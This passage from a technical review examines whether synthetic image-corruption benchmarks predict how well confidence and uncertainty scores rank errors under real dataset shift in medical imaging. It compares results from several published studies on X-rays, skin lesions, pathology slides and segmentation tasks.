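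Noise cannot be reversed like this, but it averages out over an area. At severity 1, the random fluctuation of a single pixel, 0.08, is larger than the haemorrhage's signal. The average over 100 pixels fluctuates by only 0.008, so the haemorrhage still stands out. At severity 5, that average fluctuates by 0.038, and the haemorrhage is hard to tell from chance. The benchmark keeps the label "diseased" in all these cases, even where no trace of the disease is left in the picture.

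### Imitating the faults of medical images

Snow and frost do not occur in medical images, so *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) uses corruptions suited to each kind of image. It keeps the five severities and the division by AlexNet's errors, and it covers 12 public datasets and nine imaging modalities. To choose the corruptions, Di Salvo and colleagues searched the literature on each modality for faults that occur when staff take and process the images.

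| Images | Faults imitated, besides JPEG compression and pixelation |
|---|---|
| Tissue slides and blood smears | Stain deposits, air bubbles, blur, changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation |
| Chest X-rays and abdominal CT | Four kinds of noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, gamma correction (a non-linear change in brightness) |
| Skin lesions | Black corners from the dermatoscope, characters printed by the camera, noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast |
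| Retinal photographs | Two kinds of noise, blur, lower brightness and contrast |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise, motion blur, changes in brightness, lower contrast |

They also replaced the ordinary error rate with the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class. If 90% of patients are healthy, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 10% but a balanced error of 50%.

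ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, but more on the corrupted medical images of MedMNIST-C. With AlexNet's error set to 100% on each benchmark, ResNet-50's was 76.7% on the photographs and 131.5% on the medical images. On MedMNIST-C, ResNet-50's balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on corrupted ones, while AlexNet's fell from 78.7% to 62.9%. ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a transformer, held up best, falling from 78.9% to 72.0%. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may explain the reversal, since their datasets range from 546 to 165,466 training images. The two benchmarks also use different error measures. Whatever the cause, results on corrupted photographs were a poor guide to how these networks would rank on corrupted medical images. Moving from one benchmark to the other is also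 a much smaller step than moving to a new hospital.

In a second experiment, Di Salvo and colleagues trained a smaller network with and without the corruptions. Without them, it reached an average AUC of 84.1% on the corrupted test sets. Training on the same corruptions added 9.2 points. When they left the tested category out of training, so that a network tested on blur had trained only on other faults, the gain shrank to 4.0 points. RandAugment, a standard set of image alterations that ignores the modality, added almost as much, at 3.9 points. More than half of the gain therefore depended on similarity between the training and test corruptions. Comparisons of uncertainty methods can have the same problem. If one team trains with random changes in brightness and another does not, a benchmark that includes brightness favours the first team, whatever uncertainty method it uses.

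MedMNIST-C makes the faults more plausible, but it does not show that they have the same effects as real ones. Di Salvo and colleagues did not compare their results with those from a real change of scanner, and they did not score confidence.

### Uncertainty on corrupted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) extended corruption benchmarks to assess models' confidence. They applied 16 corruption types at five severities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They compared a single network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, and several forms of variational inference.

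Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as severity increased. The table shows the lower and upper quartiles of ECE across the corrupted versions for four of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
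| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles had a large lead in the upper quartile, where the corruptions did the most damage to calibration. In the lower quartile, dropout was slightly ahead on both datasets. Temperature scaling did well on CIFAR-10 when the images stayed close to the training data, but its ECE rose from 0.022 in the lower quartile to 0.180 in the upper one. It still beat the uncorrected network on these photographs throughout the table, but it fell behind methods that respond to the individual image.

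A plausible explanation for this pattern is that temperature scaling applies the same correction to every image, however blurred, while an ensemble's averaged confidence falls when blur makes its networks disagree. To check whether ensembles benefit merely from having more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks. They found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium and high severity. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from its first five members.

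Their other experiments ranked the methods differently, so synthetic tests can disagree with one another. On handwritten digits that they rotated or moved sideways, mean-field variational inference was best under strong shift, although it had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set. They could not get the method to work well on ImageNet. On ad-click data, dropout overtook ensembles in Brier score once they had replaced more than about 60% of the entries with random ones. Temperature scaling did worse on this data than no correction.

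Ovadia and colleagues came closest to testing referral when they plotted accuracy among predictions above a given confidence. On blurred photographs, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the other methods at high confidence. However, a fixed confidence threshold retains a different number of cases for each method, so a method can look more accurate simply because it refers more cases.

### Three claims that readers took from this work

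Work of this kind has given rise to three general claims:

1. Deep ensembles give the best uncertainty under shift.
2. Calibration methods that do best on corrupted images are robust.
3. A model's uncertainty rises as its accuracy falls.

The claim about ensembles is close to Ovadia and colleagues' statement that ensembles "seem to perform the best across most metrics". The evidence is strongest for calibration on severely corrupted photographs. It is weaker for mild shifts, and it does not directly show that ensembles rank errors better. Bernhardt and colleagues tested ranking on ordinary medical test sets and found no reliable advantage for ensembles.

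Ovadia and colleagues showed that good calibration on the ordinary test set does not usually carry over to shifted data. This does not establish that developers should choose their calibration method on corrupted images instead, because the study did not test whether good calibration on those images carries over to a new hospital or scanner.

Ovadia and colleagues wrote that they would ideally like to see uncertainty rise, but they did not report that it generally did. In their experiment on newsgroup messages, only ensembles were consistently less certain on messages from unfamiliar topics.

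A rise in uncertainty is also not enough to show that a model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Suppose blur reduces a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60% and its average confidence from 95% to 90%. Average uncertainty doubles, from 5% to 10%, but the error rate rises eightfold, from 5% to 40%. If blur lowers the confidence of every prediction by the same amount, average uncertainty rises but the ranking of patients by uncertainty stays the same. Staff can use a rise in average uncertainty to detect a problem with a batch of images, but not to decide which patients to refer.

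### Corruption tests on medical scans in 2026

Three medical studies from 2026 show how important this distinction is. All three concern segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure by labelling every pixel, or every voxel in a three-dimensional scan. The usual measure of quality is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Segmentation studies often compute the error AUROC over pixels, which shows whether uncertainty can locate errors within an image, but not whether it can identify the badly segmented images that should be referred.

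In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained networks to outline brain tumours on MRI and corrupted 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, gamma changes, and a bias field (a smooth variation in brightness across the scan). They compared a single network's confidence with the disagreement among three networks, measured as the variance of their predicted probabilities.

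Under the strongest bias field, the single network's Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its ECE rose from 0.077 to 0.096, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement among the three networks, measured as variance, rose by about 23% under the bias field and 31% under blur. This supports the idea that a change in image quality can raise an ensemble's uncertainty while barely affecting a single network's. Part of the contrast arises because variance grows with the square of the spread. The 23% rise in variance corresponds to a rise of about 11% in the spread between the networks, which is about twice the single network's increase rather than nearly five times.

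Disagreement became better at detecting changed scans but slightly worse at ranking errors within them. The error AUROC, computed over voxels within each scan, fell from about 0.87 to 0.86. Shet and colleagues therefore recommend disagreement as a sign that a whole scan has changed, and note that it becomes worse at locating errors inside the scan. They kept the corruptions mild by looking at sample images, and they applied the same random pattern to every patient. On 450 cases from the challenge's official validation set, Dice was 0.050 to 0.095 lower than in their internal tests, depending on the tumour region. The strongest bias field lowered Dice by 0.018, but the model configurations differed, so the two losses are not strictly comparable. The challenge's results did not allow a test of uncertainty on those cases.

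*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) corrupted retinal photographs much more severely. The task was to outline blood vessels in a test set of 20 images. The strong setting combined noise, blur and a fourfold loss of resolution.

| Corruption | Dice | Error AUROC (pixels) | Fall in error rate after referring uncertain pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
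| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Maganti concludes that uncertainty degrades more slowly than segmentation, because Dice fell by 75% and the error AUROC by only 14%. This comparison understates the loss in uncertainty quality, because Dice can fall to 0 but an AUROC of 0.5 is already no better than chance. Measured from 0.5, the AUROC fell by about 42% under strong corruption and slightly more under mild corruption. In practice, referral removed hardly any of the errors under mild corruption (last column).

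The same study also tested two real changes of dataset, which did far less damage. On retinal photographs from two other collections, with different cameras and patients, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, while the error AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other. In this case, a prediction based on even the mild corruption would have been much too pessimistic about a new site. However, the figures are unstable. For the same uncertainty method on the same 20 uncorrupted images, Maganti reports an error AUROC of 0.722 in one experiment and 0.838 in another, a gap as large as the whole effect of strong corruption.

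Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, looked at whole image slices, which is closer to referral. They simulated brain MRI for 60 patients, trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout, and counted a slice as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.65. They tested whether failed slices had higher average uncertainty than successful ones, using 120 slices with tumours and eight corruptions at their middle severity.

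| Corruption | Average Dice | AUROC for detecting failed slices |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast change | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Missing patches | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

Brightness changes and JPEG compression caused no failures, so the AUROC is undefined for them. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more confident on the slices where it failed. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal caution that the milder corruptions caused too few failures for a reliable estimate, which applies to the blur and resolution results. Missing patches damaged the outlines more, and the failed slices still tended to have lower uncertainty than the others.

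In their abstract, they cite the result for noise, 0.843, as evidence that uncertainty can flag failures. If they had tested only missing patches, they would have concluded the opposite. The average over the six corruptions is 0.44, which is slightly worse than chance and describes none of them well. For uncertainty, the choice of corruptions can matter more than the choice of method, which can't be seen from a single averaged score.

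### What is known about accuracy

Researchers studied whether synthetic corruptions predict accuracy under real shifts before they studied whether they predict uncertainty quality. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared ImageNet classifiers on synthetic corruptions and on photographs that differ naturally from ImageNet. Robustness to the corruptions often did not carry over to the natural shifts. Classifiers that were more accurate on the ordinary test set, or were trained on more data, also did better under natural shifts, but most techniques designed to improve robustness did not help.

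In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a better choice of corruptions would help. They started with 40 candidates and grouped those that overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one makes a network more robust to the other. The six resulting groups included blurs, changes in lighting, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation. Across 21 networks, the accuracy losses from two corruptions in the same group had an average correlation of 0.67. For corruptions in different groups, the average was 0.10, so a network's resistance to blur poorly predicts its resistance to a colour change.

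They then built thousands of small benchmarks and correlated each network's accuracy loss on them with its loss on five naturally shifted test sets, which included newly collected photographs, objects seen from unusual angles, and drawings. The average correlation was 0.67 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two groups, 0.72 for those with one corruption from each of the six groups, and 0.75 for those with three from each. Benchmarks that drew unevenly on the groups did worse. A real shift usually changes many features of an image at once, so a benchmark that tests many features has a better chance of matching it.

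The improvement over existing benchmarks was modest, since ImageNet-C and a companion benchmark with gentler alterations had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70. A correlation of 0.75 means the synthetic losses account for a little over half of the variation in the natural ones. The balanced sets from Laugros and colleagues predicted losses better on drawings and artistic images, but the two existing benchmarks did better on newly collected photographs of the usual kind, which are arguably closer to the images a new hospital supplies.

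*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), a study of semantic segmentation, is more encouraging. It found a strong correlation between average performance on synthetic and real corruptions, although the correlation was weak for brightness and fog individually.

These findings do not settle whether corruption benchmarks predict uncertainty quality. A hospital that already has a classifier might need to choose between two confidence scores for it. The classifier's accuracy on both corrupted and real images is the same whichever score the hospital picks, so even a perfect match in accuracy between the two tests would not help it choose. Yet the choice can matter a great deal. At 80% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.036 for a score with an error AUROC of 0.90 and 0.100 for one that ranks cases at random.

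When the methods also differ in accuracy, agreement between the benchmark and hospital rankings can be misleading. Suppose method P has 90% accuracy and method Q 80%, both on corrupted images and at the hospital. On the corrupted images, P has an error AUROC of 0.80 and Q has 0.70. At the hospital, P has 0.70 and Q has 0.80. P still has the lower AUGRC on both tests, with 0.023 against 0.068 on the corrupted images and 0.032 against 0.052 at the hospital. The AUGRC rankings agree only because P is more accurate on both tests, even though the ranking by error AUROC is reversed at the hospital.

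## The same methods tested on corruptions and on real shift

Studies that run the same confidence scores on both corrupted and really shifted images make it easiest to judge whether corruption benchmarks predict uncertainty quality, but they are rare. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) comes close for street scenes. It found a very strong correlation between results on corrupted images and on photographs taken at night or in bad weather, and concluded that developers need not collect such photographs. But it compared how well networks segment a scene, not how well their confidence scores identify errors. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that most calibration studies rely on synthetic shifts alone.

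### Nine confidence scores on four biomedical datasets

In the fullest comparison, Bungert and colleagues measured the AURC of nine confidence scores on ordinary test images, corrupted versions of those images, and real shifts created by holding out part of the data. The corruptions were brightness changes, motion blur, elastic distortion and noise, at several intensities.

The real shifts differed by dataset. For chest X-rays, they held out one of the pooled collections. For photographs of skin lesions, they held out images from either the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York or the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona (acquisition shift), or two kinds of keratosis, one benign and one that they labelled malignant (manifestation shift). For CT images of lung nodules, they held out nodules with spiky outlines or with low texture ratings. The fourth dataset contains fluorescence microscope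 images of cells, and the shift is to ten of its 51 experimental batches, which is a real change in how the images were made but doesn't involve patients.

The table gives their results for six of the nine scores. Values are AURC in percent, averaged over three training runs, and lower is better. ConfidNet is the extra network that Bernhardt and colleagues also tested. Deep Gamblers trains the network with an extra output, called the reservation, for abstaining instead of choosing a class. DeVries and Taylor's method trains a separate confidence output.

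| Score | X-ray: corrupted | X-ray: new site | Skin: corrupted | Skin: new clinic | Skin: new subtypes | Cells: corrupted | Cells: new batches | Lung: corrupted | Lung: new forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.6 | 23.1 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | 8.18 | 12.1 |
| Dropout softmax | 17.9 | 22.1 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 7.13 | 11.5 |
| ConfidNet | 18.5 | 22.8 | 0.979 | 0.806 | 51.1 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 7.50 | 15.7 |
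| Deep Gamblers, dropout softmax | 19.0 | 24.4 | 0.893 | 0.787 | 50.1 | 54.3 | 33.2 | 9.04 | 12.9 |
| Deep Gamblers, reservation | 26.5 | 32.8 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 46.8 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 8.95 | 15.0 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 18.4 | 23.5 | 1.08 | 0.882 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 51.4 | 9.41 | 20.2 |

Corruption results predicted the error level under real shift poorly. For the plain softmax score, they underestimated error on X-rays and lung nodules and greatly overestimated it on cells. On skin lesions they were about right for a new clinic, but the AURC for new subtypes was 54 times as high as for corrupted images. On average, about half of the retained predictions on those subtypes were wrong, and none of the nine scores would have made the system usable.

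The figures below compare the order of the methods on corruptions and on real shift. Bungert and colleagues did not publish rank correlations or selection losses, so these are new calculations from their averages for all nine scores. Selection loss is in percentage points of AURC, and the last column gives the average loss from picking a score at random.

| Real shift | ρ with corrupted ranks | ρ with unshifted ranks | Loss, chosen on corrupted images | Loss, chosen on unshifted images | Loss, random choice |
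|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, acquisition | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Skin, acquisition | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Cells, acquisition | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Lung, manifestation | 0.81 | −0.51 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Skin, manifestation | −0.56 | −0.28 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

On this evidence, testing on corrupted images gives a developer information that the ordinary test set does not. In four of the five comparisons, the ranking on corrupted images was closer to the ranking under real shift than the ranking on the ordinary test set was, and in three of them the score ranked first on corrupted images was also first under real shift. The difference is clearest for X-rays, where Deep Gamblers with dropout softmax had the lowest AURC on unshifted images (14.4%) but came eighth of nine on both corrupted images and images from the new site.

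For the cell images, choosing a method by the corruption test lost 1.4 points, compared with 6.6 for a random choice, even though the test's results correlated only weakly with performance on new batches (ρ = 0.16). The test ranked ConfidNet and the DeVries–Taylor score last, and these two were also by far the worst on new batches. It failed to order the other seven correctly, but five of those were within 0.9 points of one another. For a hospital, avoiding the worst methods matters more than ranking methods that perform almost equally.

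On new subtypes of skin lesion, the scores ranked in nearly the reverse of their order on corrupted images. The two that did worst on corrupted images, the reservation and the DeVries–Taylor score, did best on the new subtypes. Choosing a score by its results on either corrupted images or the ordinary test set was worse than choosing at random.

### How far these correlations can be trusted

The nine scores are not all independent. Three of them, omitted from the first table, are entropy-based variants of the softmax and dropout scores and mostly move with them. Without these three, the correlations with the corrupted ranks become 0.83, 1.00, 0.49, 0.60 and −0.59, in the same order as before. The signs stay the same, but the correlation for cells triples and the one for lung nodules drops by a quarter. On the skin images, five of the nine scores tie to three digits in every column, so the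 perfect correlation there depends on how the other four rank relative to each other and to the tied group.

Each value comes from only three training runs, and the main results are published without their spread, so small differences could easily be noise, such as the 0.012-point gap between the best two distinct values for skin lesions at a new clinic.

Some of the agreement in AURC may also come from accuracy alone, but a few pairs of scores avoid this problem. Softmax probability and predictive entropy, for example, use the same network and make the same predictions, so any difference in AURC comes from how they rank cases. On X-rays and cells, softmax beat entropy on corrupted images and again under the real shift, both with and without dropout. That is agreement about confidence alone, in all four comparisons. However, softmax also beat entropy on the unshifted images in all four, so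 the developer would have learned nothing new from the corruptions. (On skin lesions and lung nodules there are only two classes, and for a single network the two scores then rank cases identically.)

A tougher comparison is with a developer who runs no benchmark and always uses plain softmax. That developer would have lost 1.0, 0.01, 0.6, 0.6 and 3.8 points, or about 6.0 in total, the same as choosing by corrupted images. Without the hopeless case of new skin subtypes, choosing by corrupted images does better, losing 1.4 points against 2.2. Always using dropout softmax would have lost only 3.8 points, nearly all of them on the new skin subtypes. But this is partly hindsight, because Bungert and colleagues identified dropout softmax as the best method overall from these same results. They mainly concluded that no published alternative reliably beats the softmax baseline, which is a reason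 for developers not to spend much effort on the choice.

### Reversals that the averages hide

The "corrupted" columns average over every type and intensity of corruption, and the acquisition columns for X-rays and skin average over two held-out sites. In the individual results, Bungert and colleagues found that the same score behaved in opposite ways within a single kind of shift.

The DeVries–Taylor score beat all others when the new clinic was Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but not when it was in Barcelona. A Barcelona hospital that relied on the New York result would have chosen badly, even though that result came from a real acquisition shift on the same kind of image. On X-rays, dropout worsened every score when the images were darkened and improved every score when they were brightened, at all intensities. On lung nodules, a Deep Gamblers variant was the best on brightness changes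 in either direction and the worst on noise. It was also the best on nodules with spiky outlines, but other methods beat it on the texture shift.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined how the mix of corruptions affects AUROC comparisons between error-detection scores, using one fixed classifier on ImageNet-C. The classifier's error rate ranged from 24.7% under slight brightening to 93.0% under strong impulse noise. When error rates vary this much, a score that detects errors better within each corruption type may not do so on every mixture of types. Pooling real sites can have a similar effect. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026), which tested real shifts only, found that two scores differed when all sites were pooled but were indistinguishable when cases were ranked within each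 site.

### Dropout on corrupted photographs and in new hospitals

Jaeger and colleagues tested more scores on more datasets in their FD-Shifts benchmark. Only one of the datasets, Camelyon17, is medical. It consists of small patches from lymph node slides, which the model must label as tumour or normal tissue. The shifted slides come from hospitals outside the training set. Jaeger and colleagues did not corrupt the Camelyon17 images, so their corruption results come from the photographs in CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100.

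They used a convolutional network and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows how Monte Carlo dropout affected the softmax score's AURC. Values are multiplied by 1,000, so their scale is ten times that of the percentages in the previous tables.

| Test | Convolutional network: softmax | With dropout | Transformer: softmax | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, no shift | 10.1 | 6.93 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
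| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | 304 |

The convolutional network did better with dropout on the corruption test but worse with it in new hospitals. The difference in new hospitals is small, and results on Camelyon17 varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of their usual five. It is therefore safer to say that the benefit disappeared than that dropout did harm.

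For the transformer, corrupted photographs of animals and vehicles were a better guide to dropout's effect in new hospitals than unshifted tissue images were. Dropout seemed to help on unshifted images of both kinds, but it nearly doubled AURC on the corrupted photographs and raised it from about 0.06 to 0.304 in new hospitals. A developer who had tested only on unshifted Camelyon17 images would have chosen dropout.

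The same pattern appears across all the scores. The rank correlation between the scores' results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and on new hospitals, calculated from the published averages, is 0.00 for the convolutional network (11 scores) and 0.76 for the transformer (nine scores). Much of the transformer's correlation arises because all five dropout scores did worse than all four others on both tests.

A correlation of zero again makes corrupted CIFAR-10 look less useful for choosing a score than it was. With the convolutional network, the score that did best on corrupted CIFAR-10 had an AURC 19 units above that of the best score in new hospitals, while a random choice among the 11 scores would have been 47 units above it on average. Choosing by unshifted Camelyon17 images would have led to a gap of 86 units, because the reservation score of Deep Gamblers was the best on the training hospitals and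 one of the worst outside them. But using plain softmax, without consulting any benchmark, would have led to a gap of only 11 units.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the kind of shift, because the subject of the images, the number of classes and the size of the shift also change. CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, allows a cleaner test. Jaeger and colleagues trained networks to recognise the groups, leaving out one class from each to serve as an unseen subtype, much like a manifestation shift. Across 11 scores on the convolutional network, ranks on unseen subtypes have a correlation of 0.99 with ranks on corrupted images and 0.79 with ranks on unshifted images. So corruptions can predict the order of methods very well under a shift unrelated to image quality, at least on photographs. The skin lesion results show that this does not hold for every medical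 dataset.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can distort such comparisons. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very confident softmax outputs round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. At the usual 32-bit precision, this affected 82% of the transformer's outputs on unshifted CIFAR-10 and lowered its error AUROC from 0.949 to 0.858. On Camelyon17 it affected 15% of the outputs and left the error AUROC unchanged. A developer who overlooked this could mistake the effect of rounding for a real difference in how well softmax works as a score on the two datasets. The published comparison uses 64-bit precision, which largely removes the problem.

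The networks in FD-Shifts are now several years old. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) tested eight models, most of them large networks pretrained on pathology slides, on transfers between the five Camelyon17 hospitals, but not on corruptions. We therefore still don't know whether a corruption benchmark would correctly rank confidence scores for these newer models.

### Ensembles and other methods on medical scans

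Neither Bungert and colleagues nor Jaeger and colleagues tested deep ensembles, the method that corruption benchmarks made popular. The evidence on ensembles comes from segmentation studies.

The most favourable result is from *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024), which compares scores for identifying badly segmented scans. One of these confidence scores uses an ensemble of five networks. It is the average Dice score between the two networks' outlines across all ten pairs, so it falls when the networks disagree.

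They tested this on one dataset with software corruptions and on several with real shifts:

| Dataset | Training cases | Shift in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI, single slices | 939 | Four kinds of corruption |
| Brain tumour MRI, whole scans | 235 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart MRI | 190 | Three other scanner manufacturers |
| Prostate MRI | 26 | Five other institutions |
| Covid-19 lung CT | 160 | Two datasets from other institutions |

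Zenk and colleagues found that this pairwise agreement consistently had the best AURC, with one minus the Dice score as the error. A developer who had chosen it using the corrupted slices would therefore also have chosen well for the changes in scanner and institution. The corrupted dataset was artificial in other ways, though. They shrank each slice to 64 by 64 pixels and trained with no data augmentation except mirroring, so that the corruptions would hurt performance. Each dataset also has its own kind of shift, so the shared result is better evidence that one method is strong than that corruptions can rank the others.

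*Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts* (Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert, 2024) compared an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of 20 networks and cSGHMC, with less clear-cut results. cSGHMC trains one network for a long time while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate and adding noise. It saves a copy at the end of each cycle and averages the predictions of 20 copies, so it resembles an ensemble from a single training run.

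The corruption test used CT scans of the kidneys with rectangles blanked out. The real-shift test used MRI scans, with models trained on abdominal CT scans. The table gives the ECE on each test.

| Method | Kidney CT with blanked rectangles | Abdomen, from CT to MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.041 | 0.064 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| cSGHMC | 0.003 | 0.059 |

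On the corrupted scans, cSGHMC had less than a sixth of the ensemble's calibration error. On the change from CT to MRI, it fell to third place, but its ECE was only 0.003 higher than the best method's, so the order changed little in practical terms. The size of its advantage did not carry over, which matters because a developer might accept more expensive training or less accurate outlines for a sixfold improvement. On unshifted abdominal scans, cSGHMC had a Dice score of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the ensemble.

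In the same study, the best-calibrated method also varied by corruption. On MRI scans of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, dropout was the best calibrated under severe blur. On rotated scans, cSGHMC had the lowest ECE, and the ensemble was worse than both. The ensemble was confidently wrong on both blurred and rotated scans, so a developer who had tested only those corruptions would have rejected it, even though it had the lowest ECE when the shift was from CT to MRI. Ensembles have done better on corrupted photographs, and Javanbakhat and colleagues attribute the poor result here to networks that turned out too similar to one another. A change from CT to MRI is also far larger than a change of scanner, so it poorly represents the shift most hospitals face.

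### Dropout on Covid-19 scans

In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) used the same task and trained network for both kinds of shift. They trained the network to outline lung lesions on 160 chest CT scans of Covid-19 patients. For the real shift, they used 70 scans from two outside datasets. For the synthetic shift, they altered their own 39 test scans. One set of alterations imitated image artefacts (ghosting, spikes, blur and noise), and another scaled, rotated and moved the scans.

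They then measured how well seven scores separate shifted scans from unaltered ones. This tests the detection of changed data, so it is only indirect evidence about referral. Their own method measures how far the network's internal features for a scan are from those for the training scans.

| Score | Outside datasets | Artefacts | Geometric changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
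| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Divergence from equal probabilities | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Softmax | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Energy score | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Dropout came second on the outside datasets and last on the artefacts, where it tended to assign lower uncertainty to the damaged scans than to the clean ones. The other six scores kept the same order on both. Calculated from the table, the rank correlation between artefacts and outside datasets is 0.46 over all seven scores, and dropout accounts for all of the disagreement. For the geometric changes, the correlation with the outside datasets is −0.09.

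Feature distance ranked first in all three tests, so a developer who chose the top method on either synthetic test would have chosen the best one under real shift. But a developer who used the artefact test to rule out methods would have eliminated the second-best one.

The artefacts were also harder to detect than the real shift. With a threshold set to accept 95% of the training scans, feature distance missed 4% of the outside scans but 45% of those with artefacts. Some of these misses were harmless because the network still segmented many of the weakly altered scans well.

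Calibration gave different results for the same uncertainty scores. González and colleagues measured it with a version of ECE for segmentation, which compares each scan's uncertainty with its Dice score. The methods' ranking on synthetic artefacts predicted their ranking on outside datasets very well, with a correlation of 0.95, and temperature scaling was the best method on both. But on the outside datasets, it scored best because it gave most scans a similar, middling uncertainty, which doesn't help in choosing which scans to check.

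The order of the scores was also more stable than their values in a second real test, on scans from the study's own hospital cohort. Half of these patients had Covid-19 and half did not. The seven scores ranked the same in both groups, except that the top two swapped places. The artefact ranking was similar, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.86, again calculated from the published values. But temperature scaling separated the Covid-19 patients from the original test scans with an AUC of 0.78, and the other patients with an AUC of only 0.06. Its result on artefacts, 0.50, predicted neither figure well.

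### Calibration of newer networks

Corruption benchmarks helped establish that networks become overconfident when data shift. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) checked whether this still holds for newer designs. They compared three older networks with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet and two collections of naturally shifted photographs.

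The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a less accurate older transformer. As the corruptions became more severe, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. In this case, corruptions correctly predicted the direction of change under a natural shift for both generations.

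ECE can fall under shift while the error rate rises, so a lower ECE does not mean the network is safer. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence. If a shift reduces its accuracy to 78% and its confidence to 75%, the gap between them shrinks from nine points to three only because accuracy fell more than confidence, and the error rate rises from 14% to 22%.

The corruption tests also showed that recalibration can make calibration worse under shift. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, it raised ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no correction. Every recalibration method that Hekler and colleagues tried also made EVA's calibration worse on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, recalibration still helped on ImageNet-V2 but did harm on ImageNet-A, a much harder collection of photographs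 chosen because an older network had misclassified them. A benchmark with a range of severities can therefore show that a correction will fail once the shift is severe enough, but a developer still has to guess how severe the shift at a new hospital will be.

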